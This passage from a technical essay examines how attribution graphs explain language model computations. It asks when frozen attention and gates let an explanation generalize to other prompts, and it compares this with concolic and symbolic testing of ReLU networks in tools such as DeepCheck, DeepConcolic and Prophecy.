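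The local replacement model still contains every feature in the transcoder, so a change to its input may also activate features that were inactive on the original prompt. The graph has nodes only for features that were active on that prompt. In the acronym example, a feature just below its threshold would be missing from the graph even if a small change to the prompt would activate it.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which silent features matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. To understand why the model answers a question, an analyst may need to know why the "can't answer" features are off. An analyst who suspects that a particular silent feature matters can add it to the graph by hand. The edges into it can still explain its input because, as Mazur and colleagues point out, the sum is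 exact whether or not the feature is active. But the analyst can't tell from the graph which of the millions of silent features to check.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important ones in three steps:

1. They replace each edge with its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. In the table, the four sources would have shares of 60, 20, 13 and 7 percent.
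2. They measure each node's influence on the output by multiplying the shares along every path from the node to the output and adding up the results. If several output tokens are in the graph, each counts in proportion to its probability.
3. They keep the most influential nodes until these account for 80 percent of the total influence, and then the edges that account for 98 percent of what remains.

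The second step does not require listing the paths one by one. If a matrix A contains the shares, then the total influence along paths of every length is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

With these settings, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and the pruned graph explains about 20 percent less of the behavior. The 20 percent is a drop in scores calculated from the graph, not in the model's accuracy or the probability of its answer. Because the calculation ignores signs, pruning can keep two strong edges that cancel each other out.

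The researchers chose the thresholds by hand to balance detail against readability. For another invented name, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", they compared four settings. The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph explains, with removed nodes counted as errors:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
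| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

People then label each remaining feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, and they group features with similar roles. In the "DAG" graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter, D, matters, so the researchers combine the three into one group. The diagrams they publish are simpler still, and deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that identify an addition problem as mathematics.

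### The finished graph for "DAG"

The simplified graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features at the end of the prompt that promote its first letter in the right place. Attention heads carry the information there, and the MLPs amplify it. "Digital" and "Analytics" both contribute to features for answers that start with "DA", and all three words contribute to features that promote "DAG". Other edges run directly from the words to the output and represent information that attention heads carry without any further MLP step.

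Other features represent the context. Some are active inside an acronym, and others respond to an N at the start of one. They also raise the logit of "DAG", presumably because they indicate that the next token should continue an acronym whose first letter is already there.

"National" has almost no influence in the graph. The prompt already contains its N, so the model doesn't need to copy it into the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the attention heads attend, perhaps by helping them find the words whose initials are still missing. The graph cannot show such an effect because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. If they are right, changing "National" could change the answer even though the graph has hardly any edges from it.

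This omission matters more when the task depends mainly on where the model attends. Given a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B. The graph traced the answer to features at option B but did not show how the model had recognized 1945 as correct. Kamath and colleagues have since developed a way to explain attention scores too, which a later section covers.

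### Tools for building graphs in 2026

Training the cross-layer transcoder is the step that takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 hours. Most users therefore rely on transcoders that others have published.

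The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) can load such transcoders for Gemma 2 and 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, including models with up to 27 billion parameters. It uses cross-layer or per-layer transcoders, depending on the model. Its default pruning settings are the same 80 and 98 percent. Users can also change a feature's activation and see how the output changes. The website Neuronpedia offers the library through a browser.

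Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen also mention Attribute, a separate library from the research group EleutherAI. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training your own transcoders and building graphs. Neuronpedia (2026) has added a tool that includes attention in the graphs. The tool comes from OpenMOSS, the group behind the work of Ge and colleagues.

Researchers have also adapted the method to models that work with images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images and text. Mazur and colleagues built graphs for the image generator FLUX.1 and published their code. FLUX.1 refines an image over several steps, so each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, not the finished image.

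## Theory: which frozen parts behave like branch conditions

A concolic tool's explanation of one run also holds for another input if that input takes the same branches and leaves the concretized values unchanged. The same two requirements apply to the local replacement model used to build an attribution graph. Its gates act as branches, and its attention patterns, normalization denominators and error terms are concretized values.

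The inequality from a branch can hold for a wide range of inputs, unlike the equation from a concretized value, which almost any change can break.

| Part of the local replacement model | Counterpart in a concolic run | What another prompt must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | Instructions between branches | Nothing |
| A feature's gate | Branch | One inequality |
| One head's attention weights over n positions | Concretized value | n − 1 equations |
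| A normalization denominator | Concretized value | One equation |
| The error term at one layer and position | Concretized value | One equation per entry of the vector |

The learned weights place no condition on other inputs because they are the same in every run. Ameisen and colleagues divide each edge between two features into a part that goes straight through the residual stream and a part that attention heads carry. The first part is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight, so it is computed the same way on every prompt, except for the normalization denominators. The second part also depends on where the heads attended.

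### Gates as branches

In the acronym example with invented numbers, the target feature had a threshold of 0.5. Its input was 0.45 times the activation of the "Analytics" feature, plus 0.4 from everything else. If only that activation changes, and A is its new value, the target stays on as long as

0.45A + 0.4 > 0.5, or A > 0.22

On the original prompt A was 4, so there is plenty of room. Within that room, the edges give the target's activation exactly.

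Inactive features have gates too. Suppose the transcoder also contains a feature that receives 0.3A and has a threshold of 1.5. On the original prompt its input is 1.2, so it is off and has no node in the graph. It turns on once A exceeds 5, and may then change the output in ways that no edge describes. The complete condition is 0.22 < A ≤ 5, but only the lower limit can be worked out from the graph.

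A concolic tool would have recorded both limits. In the programs that Gopinath and colleagues derive from ReLU networks, every unit contributes a condition, whether or not it is active. A full path condition for the largest transcoder of the 18-layer model would contain 10 million inequalities per token. The graph includes only active features, an average of 88 per token, so it leaves out more than 100,000 gates for every one it includes.

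Because gates are inequalities, they can settle cases that nobody has run. Consider a feature at the equals sign of a small addition problem. If the attention patterns and denominators are the same for all the problems, the feature's input is one number that depends on the first operand plus another that depends on the second:

h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + constant

Suppose the feature is on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The inputs in these two cases have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because each pair uses u(1), u(2), v(3) and v(4) once:

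h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If both terms on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the feature is also on for a sum of 4 or 6. Ameisen and colleagues use this argument to show that no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two operands. The model needs an intermediate step, and they found features that perform it by responding to particular combinations of operands, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

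These branches belong to the transcoder. The MLPs in most language models use smooth activation functions with no threshold, so the neurons a feature replaces may fade gradually where the feature switches off abruptly. A path condition made of gates therefore describes paths through the replacement model. Experiments are needed to determine whether the original model changes its behavior at the same points.

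### Frozen values as equations

A head's attention weights come from its scores through softmax. For two positions j and k, the ratio of the weights depends only on the difference between the scores:

weight(j) / weight(k) = e^(score(j) − score(k))

If the weights stay the same, so do all these ratios, and therefore all the score differences. Conversely, the differences determine the ratios, which determine the weights because the weights must sum to 1. With n positions, the n − 1 differences between the first score and each of the others determine all the rest, so the weights are unchanged exactly when those n − 1 differences are unchanged.

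For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 5, 4 and 3 give the same weights because every score rose by 3. But raising only the last of the original scores, from 0 to 0.5, changes all three weights, to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14.

A frozen denominator adds one equation, which requires the new vector to have the same standard deviation, or root mean square, as the old one. If the true denominator rises from 10 to 11 while the frozen model still divides by 10, the model's result is 10 percent too large. This error changes the normalized vector's size but not its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen denominators are why their local replacement model predicted the direction of some perturbation effects much better than the size.

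An error term is harder to preserve because it has as many entries as the residual stream. The frozen model is exact on a new prompt only if the transcoder's error there matches its error on the original prompt in every entry.

Godefroid's hash example, where the program tests whether x equals hash(y) and hash(42) is 567, suggests three ways to treat such a value.

- **Pin the input.** The condition requires y = 42. This is sound but covers no other y. In a transformer, every token up to a position can affect the attention pattern there, so pinning the inputs generally means keeping the whole prompt.
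- **Require the same value.** The condition is hash(y) = 567, which some other y might also satisfy. The equations for score differences are of this type.
- **Ignore the dependence.** The tool treats 567 as a constant and lets y vary. Anyone who applies an attribution graph's edges to a new prompt without checking the attention patterns does the same thing.

The frozen model is guaranteed to be exact only on inputs where every frozen quantity keeps its original value. It can happen to be exact on other inputs. For example, if a head shifts weight from one position to another that holds the same information, its output does not change.

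The closest match in software to a frozen attention weight is CUTE's formula 3Y for the product of x and y, which freezes x at 3 and lets y vary. An attention head also multiplies a weight by a vector, and the graph freezes only the weight. But a tester can change x and y separately, whereas the attention weight and the copied vector usually depend on the same tokens. The frozen weight stays correct only if the new prompt changes the vector without changing anything that determines the weight.

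### Counting the equations

The number of equations gives a rough idea of how many inputs could satisfy them. Take a model with the shape of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. Suppose its transcoder is perfect, so every error term is zero on every prompt, and ignore the gates and denominators.

In a prompt of 10 tokens, the first position can attend only to itself and adds no equation. The second adds one, the third adds two, and so on up to nine for the tenth, which makes 45 per head. With 144 heads, there are 6,480 equations. The input has 10 embeddings of 768 numbers each, or 7,680 coordinates. If the equations are independent, each one removes one direction in which the embeddings can vary, and 1,200 remain.

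| Tokens | Attention equations | Input coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,480 | 7,680 |
| 11 | 7,920 | 8,448 |
| 12 | 9,504 | 9,216 |
| 100 | 712,800 | 76,800 |

With 12 or more tokens, there are more equations than coordinates. The original embeddings still solve all of them, but if the equations are independent, no other nearby embeddings do. The gap widens with length because the number of equations grows with the square of the number of tokens.

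The exact crossing point depends on what the explanation has to cover. If it covers only the next-token prediction, the last layer's heads matter only at the last position. Dropping their equations at other positions moves the crossing point from 12 tokens to 13.

The independence of the equations is an assumption, and it can't hold perfectly. GPT-2's normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, so adding the same number to every entry of a token's embedding changes no attention score. The equations therefore leave that direction unconstrained for each token, however many equations there are. Heads may also duplicate one another, and a duplicate head's equations add no new constraints. Nobody appears to have measured how many of the equations are independent in a trained model.

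Real transcoders are imperfect, and their error terms add many more equations. With 12 layers and 768 entries per layer, they add 9,216 equations per token, while each token has only 768 input coordinates. If those equations were independent, no other nearby embedding could satisfy them all, even in a prompt of one token.

The count shows that an attribution graph, unlike a path condition made only of inequalities, has no sizable region of inputs where it is guaranteed to be exact. The graph may still be useful on other prompts, but any useful generalization has to be approximate or concern only part of what the model does.

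### From exactness to tolerance

For a single head, the size of the error has a simple limit. Let w_j be the recorded weight on position j, w′_j the weight on the new input, and v_j the vector that the head would copy from that position on the new input. The frozen head outputs the sum of w_j · v_j, and the real one outputs the sum of w′_j · v_j. Subtracting gives:

error = Σ_j (w_j − w′_j) · v_j

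‖error‖ ≤ Σ_j |w_j − w′_j| · ‖v_j‖

The error is at most the sum, over all positions, of the absolute change in attention weight times the length of the copied vector. For example, if the weights change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the copied vectors have lengths 2, 3 and 5, the error is at most 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 0.5.

The actual error is often smaller. The changes in weight sum to zero, so in this example the error is 0.1 times the difference between the first two vectors. If those vectors point in the same direction, the error's length is only 0.1.

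This limit applies to one head that receives the correct input. In a full model, the error enters the residual stream and changes later scores, denominators and gates. It may shrink or push a feature across its threshold.

Attention heads that put almost all their weight on one position behave much more like branches. With two positions, if the first position's score exceeds the second's by d, the second position's weight is 1 / (1 + e^d). When d falls from 10 to 5, this weight rises only from 0.00005 to 0.007, but when d falls from 1 to 0.5, it rises from 0.27 to 0.38. If d is at least 5, the head's weights are therefore within 0.007 of 0 and 1, and an analyst who accepts that error can replace the equation with the inequality d ≥ 5.

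An example from Kamath and colleagues shows attention acting somewhat like a two-way branch. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, but one set of attention heads ("concordance heads") carries the information when the color fits, and another set ("discordance heads") carries it when the color does not.

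Color features and banana features interact to determine which set of heads attends. A local replacement model built from the "yellow" prompt would freeze the attention weights from that run, and with them the step that distinguishes "yellow" from "red". Replacing "yellow" with "red" would then change the color features, but the heads could not switch.

**Conclusions that need less precision.** An explanation that says how strongly a feature fires needs more than one that says only whether it fires. In the acronym example, a head with a weight of 0.5 on "Analytics" contributed 1.8 to the target's input, and the other sources contributed 0.4. If only this weight changes, to w, the target stays on as long as

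3.6w + 0.4 > 0.5, or w > 0.03

The graph predicts the target's exact activation only if the weight remains 0.5, but "Analytics" still switches the target on as long as the weight stays above 0.03. A loosely worded explanation can therefore hold on many prompts where the graph's numbers are wrong.

**Conditions that don't matter.** An analyst can also drop a frozen value if nothing in the explanation depends on it. In Godefroid's example, a program sets x to hash(y) and then tests whether y equals 10. A tool that fixes y at its current value as soon as it reaches the hash can no longer negate the test. If it waits until a branch uses x, it can still change y and take the other side of the test.

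In a transformer, a head's attention pattern is irrelevant to a feature if the vectors the head copies have no effect on that feature's input. Suppose an explanation of a 10-token prompt depends on only five heads, and only on where they attend from the last position. That leaves 5 × 9 = 45 attention equations instead of 6,480. But if the vectors those heads copy depend on earlier heads, the earlier heads' equations must be included too.

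Pruning does not reliably find the irrelevant conditions, because it removes nodes with little influence in the original prompt's graph, and that graph does not include influence on attention. In the acronym prompt, "National" has hardly any edges, but if it helps the attention heads find the other words, any condition on it is relevant.

**Keeping attention symbolic.** Godefroid's higher-order method leaves an unknown function in the path condition instead of replacing it with a number. For attention, the closest equivalent is the method of Kamath and colleagues, who rewrite each score as a sum over pairs of features. In simplified form:

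score = Σ (activation at the reading position) × (activation at the position read from) × (fixed weight for the pair)

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. If the two activations are 2 and 3 and the weight is 0.5, the pair contributes 3 to the score. If both activations rise by 10 percent, the contribution rises by 21 percent, to 3.63. The formula lets an analyst see which changes to a prompt would disturb a score.

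It explains scores one at a time, but the attention pattern depends on how each score compares with those at other positions. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find the important reasons a head did not attend elsewhere. In Neuronpedia's newer graphs, available for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, each attention node lists the feature pairs that contribute most to it.

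### A gate behind a frozen weight

A function of one variable is enough to show how frozen attention can mislead a gate. Take a head that reads from two positions. The first holds a number x, which is also its score. The second holds 0 and has a score of 1. The head's weight on the first position is then

a(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − 1))

This is the sigmoid function, shifted so that it equals 0.5 at x = 1. The head outputs

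y = a(x) · x

An explanation of the run at x = 1 freezes the weight at 0.5 and predicts y = 0.5x. At x = 2 it predicts 1.0, but the weight has risen to 0.73, so the correct output is 1.46.

Now suppose a feature takes y as its input and is on when y exceeds 0.4. On the original run, y is 0.5, so the feature is on. The frozen model predicts that it stays on as long as 0.5x > 0.4, which means x > 0.8. At x = 0.83, the predicted input is 0.415, which is just above the threshold. But the true weight at that x is 0.458, so the true input is 0.380 and the feature is off.

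In a program, this would be a divergence, and it happens for every x between 0.80 and about 0.86. The inequality has the right form, but its boundary is in the wrong place because its formula contains a frozen value. The unsound condition in the hash example fails for the same reason.

Gates can therefore hide or magnify errors caused by attention. At x = 0.9, the frozen model predicts an input of 0.45 and the true input is 0.43. The feature is on in both cases, so the error stays small. At x = 0.83, an error of 0.035 in the input becomes an error of 0.415 in the activation, because the feature is on in the frozen model but actually off.

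### Is the frozen model a Taylor approximation?

The one-variable head shows to what extent Ameisen and colleagues' comparison with a Taylor approximation holds. A first-order Taylor approximation is the tangent, the straight line that matches both the curve's value and its slope at the chosen point.

At x = 1, the slope of y = a(x) · x has two parts. Raising x raises the number the head copies, which contributes 0.5. It also raises the head's weight on that number, which contributes another 0.25. The true slope is 0.75, but the frozen form includes only the first part, so its slope is 0.5.

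| x | True output | Frozen form, 0.5x | Tangent, 0.75x − 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.01 | 0.5075 | 0.5050 | 0.5075 |
| 1.1 | 0.577 | 0.550 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 1.462 | 1.000 | 1.250 |

When x rises from 1 to 1.01, the output rises by 0.0075, but the frozen form predicts a rise of 0.005. It misses a third of the change, and a smaller step would not reduce that fraction. The tangent's error, by contrast, shrinks much faster than the step. At x = 0.83, the tangent gives 0.373 and correctly predicts that the feature is off.

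The frozen form can even get the direction of a change wrong. Suppose another head attends less to a position as the number x there grows, with a weight of 1 / (1 + e^(4(x − 1))). At x = 1, the weight is again 0.5, and the frozen form predicts that raising x raises the output. But at x = 1.1, the weight drops to 0.40 and the output falls from 0.50 to 0.44.

A frozen model therefore matches the original model exactly at one point, as a Taylor approximation would, but it is not generally as accurate for small changes. The error terms cause the same problem even if attention doesn't change. For example, if the transcoder always predicts zero, the local replacement model still gives the correct output on the original prompt, but its MLP outputs don't respond to even the smallest change.

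Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the local replacement model predicts the effects of perturbations, but they also froze the attention patterns in the original model. Their test can detect a transcoder with the wrong slope, but not the missing third in the one-variable example.

Researchers use the frozen form because an attribution graph divides up the activation that actually occurred, and its contributions must add up to that total. The frozen form attributes the whole output of 0.5 to x, while the tangent gives 0.75 and needs a constant of −0.25 to correct the total. Ge and colleagues stress that their graph is strictly linear for a given input without approximating any nonlinear function by a linear one. This is correct for that input, and it is consistent with the frozen form having the wrong slope.

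Kamath and colleagues give up part of this advantage to explain attention. They build their graphs from residual stream features instead of transcoder features, so they have to use gradients to trace attributions through the original MLPs. The comparison with a Taylor approximation is more literal for those steps. They warn that the resulting attributions may be highly local to the prompt.

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, carries the freezing further. Many open models consist of operations that have the form A(x) · x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. Golden freezes all of these matrices at their values for one prompt, including the factor in each MLP's curve that corresponds to a gate. The whole model then reduces to one matrix per token:

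y = Σ_i J_i · x_i

Here x_i is the embedding of token i, y is the vector from which the model predicts the next token, and the matrices J_i form what Golden calls the detached Jacobian. For Qwen 3 14B, this sum reproduces y with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double-precision arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian also includes the effect of x on A(x), so using it in the sum does not reproduce y, even approximately. In the one-variable head, for example, multiplying x = 1 by the frozen slope gives the correct output of 0.5, while multiplying it by the true slope gives 0.75.

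Such precision on one prompt implies nothing about other prompts, and Golden doesn't claim otherwise. Golden calls the mapping "pointwise" linear, in contrast to the piecewise linear mapping of a ReLU network, and warns that the matrices will be extremely different a short distance away.

In a pilot steering experiment, Golden also applied the matrices from one prompt to other prompts. The matrices came from "The Golden Gate", which the models continue with "Bridge". At a middle layer, Golden multiplied these matrices by the new prompt's embeddings and blended the result with the layer's normal activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued the prompt "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge.

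Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture meaning. It also fits the view of frozen parts as concretized values, since the matrices carried the first prompt's answer over to an unrelated prompt. But the paper reports only three such examples, each from a different model, and because the matrices were blended with normal activations, it is hard to tell how much they would get wrong on their own.

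### Prompts are discrete and differ in length

The equation count and the slopes assume that embeddings can vary continuously. Researchers can make continuous changes inside a model, for instance by changing a feature's activation by 1 percent, but users can only change tokens. Golden argues that accuracy very close to a prompt matters less because there may be no other prompt that close.

A wrong slope does little harm if nobody makes a tiny change. But the smallest real change, replacing one token, may already be a large step. In the one-variable example, it might correspond to moving from 1 to 2, where the tangent is also wrong. Even if 1,200 directions remain open for a 10-token prompt, there may be no other sequence of real tokens along them.

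In a model that reads only from earlier positions, two prompts that begin with the same tokens have identical activations, attention patterns, denominators and error terms throughout the shared beginning. The parts of a graph that explain features at those positions are therefore certain to generalize exactly to any prompt with the same beginning.

The guarantee does not extend to the last position, which produces the prediction. If only the last token of a 10-token prompt changes, each head can change only its last row of weights. A model with GPT-2 small's shape then has 144 × 9 = 1,296 attention equations for the new token's 768 coordinates. The equations outnumber the coordinates for prompts of seven tokens or more.

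The frozen model also isn't defined on a longer prompt, because a head with 10 recorded weights at the last position has none for an eleventh token. An analyst can still ask whether the model uses the same mechanism on two prompts of different lengths, but first has to decide which positions correspond. For example, adding a word to "National Digital Analytics Group" may move "Analytics" one place to the right without changing its role.

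### Five predictions

If the mapping is right, it should be possible to observe the following:

1. **An explanation is exact while the gates and frozen values hold.** In a network whose only nonlinear parts are gates, the formula from one run should be exact throughout a region of inputs and fail only beyond its boundary. In a transformer, this should also hold when an experimenter freezes the attention patterns, denominators and error terms in both the original and the explanation, until a gate flips.
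2. **Once attention can move, small changes cause errors.** The error should usually appear without any gate flipping and grow roughly in proportion to a small change. It should be largest where a head divides its attention between positions with very different contents, and smallest where one position has a clear lead. Experiments that freeze attention in both models will miss it.
3. **Prompts that share a graph form clusters.** Prompts should have similar graphs if they activate the same features and direct the heads to corresponding positions, for example because they differ only in the words that the heads copy. Similar wording alone is not enough, as "yellow" and "red" show in the banana example.
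4. **Dropping irrelevant conditions widens the coverage.** A claim about one mechanism, or about whether a feature turns on, should hold for more prompts than the full graph with all its numbers. The gain should disappear if the dropped conditions turn out to affect the mechanism through attention.
5. **A graph is silent about branches not taken.** A feature that was off on the original prompt has no node, and a head's alternative targets have no edges. If a rare phrase triggers a different mechanism, the graph of an ordinary prompt should give no warning of it, even if it explains that prompt perfectly.

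## Tests that run neural networks symbolically

One run of a ReLU network yields an exact formula without freezing anything, because the gates are the network's only nonlinear parts. Since 2018, researchers have run such networks through symbolic tools, mostly to find inputs that the networks get wrong. Their experiments also show how many other inputs follow the same path as a given run, and how many more an explanation covers when it drops some of the path's conditions.

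### One image, one path

Gopinath and colleagues built DeepCheck, a tool that turns each ReLU unit into an if-statement. They tried it on a network that recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images. The network passes 784 pixel values through four layers of ten units and classifies 92 percent of images correctly.

DeepCheck runs the network on one image in concolic mode. Alongside each unit's value, it keeps 784 coefficients that show how the value depends on each pixel:

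1. Each pixel starts with a coefficient of 1 for itself and 0 for all other pixels.
2. At each unit, the tool combines the previous layer's coefficients using the same weights as for the values.
3. If the unit is off, the tool sets all its coefficients to 0.

DeepCheck expresses each digit's score as a linear formula in the pixel values. A pixel's contribution to the score is its coefficient times its value, and DeepCheck can use these contributions to rank pixels by importance. Each edge in an attribution graph is a similar product, the source's activation times its effect on the target per unit of activation.

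To look for errors, DeepCheck leaves one pixel symbolic and keeps the other 783 at their original values. It uses a solver to look for a pixel value that satisfies every condition on the path but gives a different digit the highest score. The solver succeeded on all ten images tested, one of each digit. The number of pixels that could be changed this way ranged from 1, for the images of 2, 3 and 6, to 47 for the image of 7. Turning one pixel of the 3 black made the network classify it as an 8.

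For two-pixel changes, the researchers considered only the 39 most important pixels of each image, which form 741 pairs. Between 48 and 651 of these pairs worked, depending on the image.

The altered 3 follows the same path as the original, so the formula from the first run still gives the network's exact scores, with 8 the highest. The network can therefore label an image on this path as something other than a 3, because the path condition guarantees only that the formula holds. To guarantee the label too, an analyst has to add nine inequalities, which require the score for 3 to exceed each of the others.

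### Finding an input on a neighboring path

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepConcolic, a tool that builds a set of test inputs to meet a coverage goal. One goal is for each unit to turn on in at least one test. For each unit that no test has turned on yet, the tool picks the existing test in which the unit comes closest to turning on and looks for a similar input that turns it on.

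The search uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. The constraints keep every unit in the earlier layers in its current state and require the target unit to be on. The best solution is the input closest to the old one.

A small network that Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use as an example shows how this works. It has two inputs and four units:

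a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)

The score for class 1 is c − d, and the score for class 2 is d − c. On the input (1, −2), units a and c are on, and b and d are off. To turn b on, x₁ + x₂ must be positive. If distance means the largest change to either input, the closest solution raises both by slightly more than 0.5, to about (1.5, −1.5).

Turning d on is impossible from this starting point because, with a on and b off, the input to d is −0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is always negative. Yet d is on for the input (4, 3), where b is also on. Each linear program searches only one combination of earlier states, so finding an existing solution may require a different starting input.

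DeepConcolic turned on 97.6 percent of the units in an MNIST network and 85 percent of those in a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. In the MNIST experiment, 13.9 percent of the tests were adversarial examples, which were close to a correctly labeled image but received a different label. The smallest change that produced a different label was one brightness level out of 255.

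Tests can cover most units in a network but few of its paths. Two tests could be enough to turn each of 100 units both on and off, but those units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of states. Sun and colleagues consider covering every combination intractable in a network of practical size.

### Keeping only the conditions a label needs

The 2019 paper with the small network also introduced the method behind Prophecy, a tool that searches for partial activation patterns, which fix some units as on or off and leave the rest free. A pattern is useful if every input that fits it gets the same label. The search tests the prediction that an explanation covers more inputs when it drops irrelevant conditions.

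In the small network, the path of (1, −2) and two partial patterns compare as follows:

| Pattern | Inputs it covers | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| a and c on, b and d off | A quarter of the plane | Formula and label |
| a on, b off | The same quarter | Formula and label |
| c on, d off | About 44 percent of the plane | Label only |

Dropping the conditions on c and d adds no inputs to the pattern, because the conditions on a and b already imply them. Dropping the conditions on a and b instead extends the pattern to every input that the network assigns to class 1. The pattern still explains the label at one of these inputs, (1, 0), but b is on there, so the formula from the original path, 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, no longer gives the correct score for class 1. The formula gives 0.5, and the actual score is 0.3.

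For a larger network, Prophecy can find a partial pattern by starting with the full path of one input:

1. It drops all conditions on the last layer and asks a solver whether every input that satisfies the remaining conditions still gets the same label.
2. If so, it drops the next layer back, and continues until the label is no longer certain.
3. It restores the conditions on that layer and tries dropping them one at a time, keeping only those the label needs.

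Gopinath and colleagues applied this to an MNIST network with ten layers of ten ReLU units and counted how many images in the dataset fit each resulting pattern. These are five of the 22 patterns they list:

| Conditions that remain | Label | Images that fit |
|---|---|---|
| All of layer 1, one unit of layer 2 | 6 | 3,904 |
| All of layers 1 and 2 | 0 | 1,928 |
| All of layer 1, six units of layer 2 | 1 | 2 |
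| All of layers 1 to 9 | 9 | 10 |
| All of layers 1 to 10 | 9 | 1 |

The last pattern is a full path and fits only the image it came from. Dropping conditions can make a pattern fit many more images, but the number of conditions poorly predicts how many. A pattern with 11 conditions fits 3,904 images, while one with 16 fits two. Half of the 22 patterns fit 19 images or fewer.

The researchers saw a similar difference in a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network has six layers of 50 units and recommends whether to turn. About 109,000 of their 384,221 inputs fit a fifth-layer pattern for "clear of conflict", the advice that no turn is needed. They recorded the full path through the first five layers for 5,532 of these inputs and found 3,600 distinct paths, or about 1.5 inputs per path. More densely spaced inputs would raise that average, but a pattern in one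 layer clearly groups many inputs that take different paths to it.

This grouping can make it harder to say, in terms of the original inputs, when a pattern applies. The conditions on a full path form a single convex region of inputs, one without dents or holes, which linear programming can describe. A pattern in a later layer may correspond to many such regions. Such a pattern may also be too broad. The solver confirmed the fifth-layer pattern for "clear of conflict" only after the researchers had added conditions to it.

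Prophecy can also show which parts of an input matter. For one ACAS Xu input, it fixed two angles and the distance between the aircraft, and found that the speeds of both aircraft were irrelevant to a pattern that guarantees "clear of conflict". Experts on the system confirmed that this was a valid property they had not known about.

Later work supports using activation patterns rather than small regions around single inputs. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), Geng, Le and colleagues found that the regions a verifier could prove safe around reference inputs were generally too small to include test images. They proposed using activation patterns common to a whole class instead. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the least restrictive pattern that still allows a proof, because such a pattern may cover a much larger region.

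### Rules learned from examples

Calling a solver for every dropped condition is slow, so Prophecy can also learn rules from data. It runs the network on many inputs, records the units in one layer, and trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the inputs according to one unit at a time. Each route through the tree is a possible rule. Prophecy keeps only the routes on which all training inputs have the same outcome, so no rule has exceptions in the training data.

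Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, tested such rules on new images. Precision is the share of images fitting a rule that have the predicted outcome, and recall is the share of images with that outcome that fit the rule. The first three rules are for an MNIST network:

| Predicted outcome | Type of rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified as 2 | On/off states | 94.7% | 18.4% |
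| Correctly classified as 5 | Neuron values | 100% | 78.2% |
| Misclassified | Neuron values | 80% | 30% |
| CLIP is correct | Neuron values | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| CLIP is wrong | Neuron values | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The rule for 2 fixes the states of 15 of the 32 units in a layer. All 917 training images that produced these states followed the rule, but about one in twenty of the test images that produced them did not. The rule covers less than a fifth of the 2s that the network classifies correctly, so the network must usually reach this answer through other combinations of states.

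The rule for 5 explains less, although its recall is much higher. It applies to the last layer, which has ten neurons and appears to hold the scores for the ten digits. If the neurons are in numerical order, the rule requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and the score for every other digit except 9 to be below 1,780. This nearly restates the network's answer, so the rule's high recall is weak evidence that the images share the computation that led to it.

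To prove a rule, Prophecy finds the training images that fit it and records the lowest and highest value of every pixel and of every neuron in the layer. It then uses a solver called Marabou to check, for each digit other than the one the rule predicts, whether any image within these ranges gives that digit a higher score. If Marabou shows that no such image exists for any of these nine digits, the rule holds throughout the ranges. The proof doesn't cover images that fit the rule but have a pixel outside its range.

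Marabou proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds. For the rule for 2, it ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. When this happens, the tool narrows the ranges, first to the neuron values of a single image and then to that image's pixels as well. The final step always succeeds, but the proof covers only that image.

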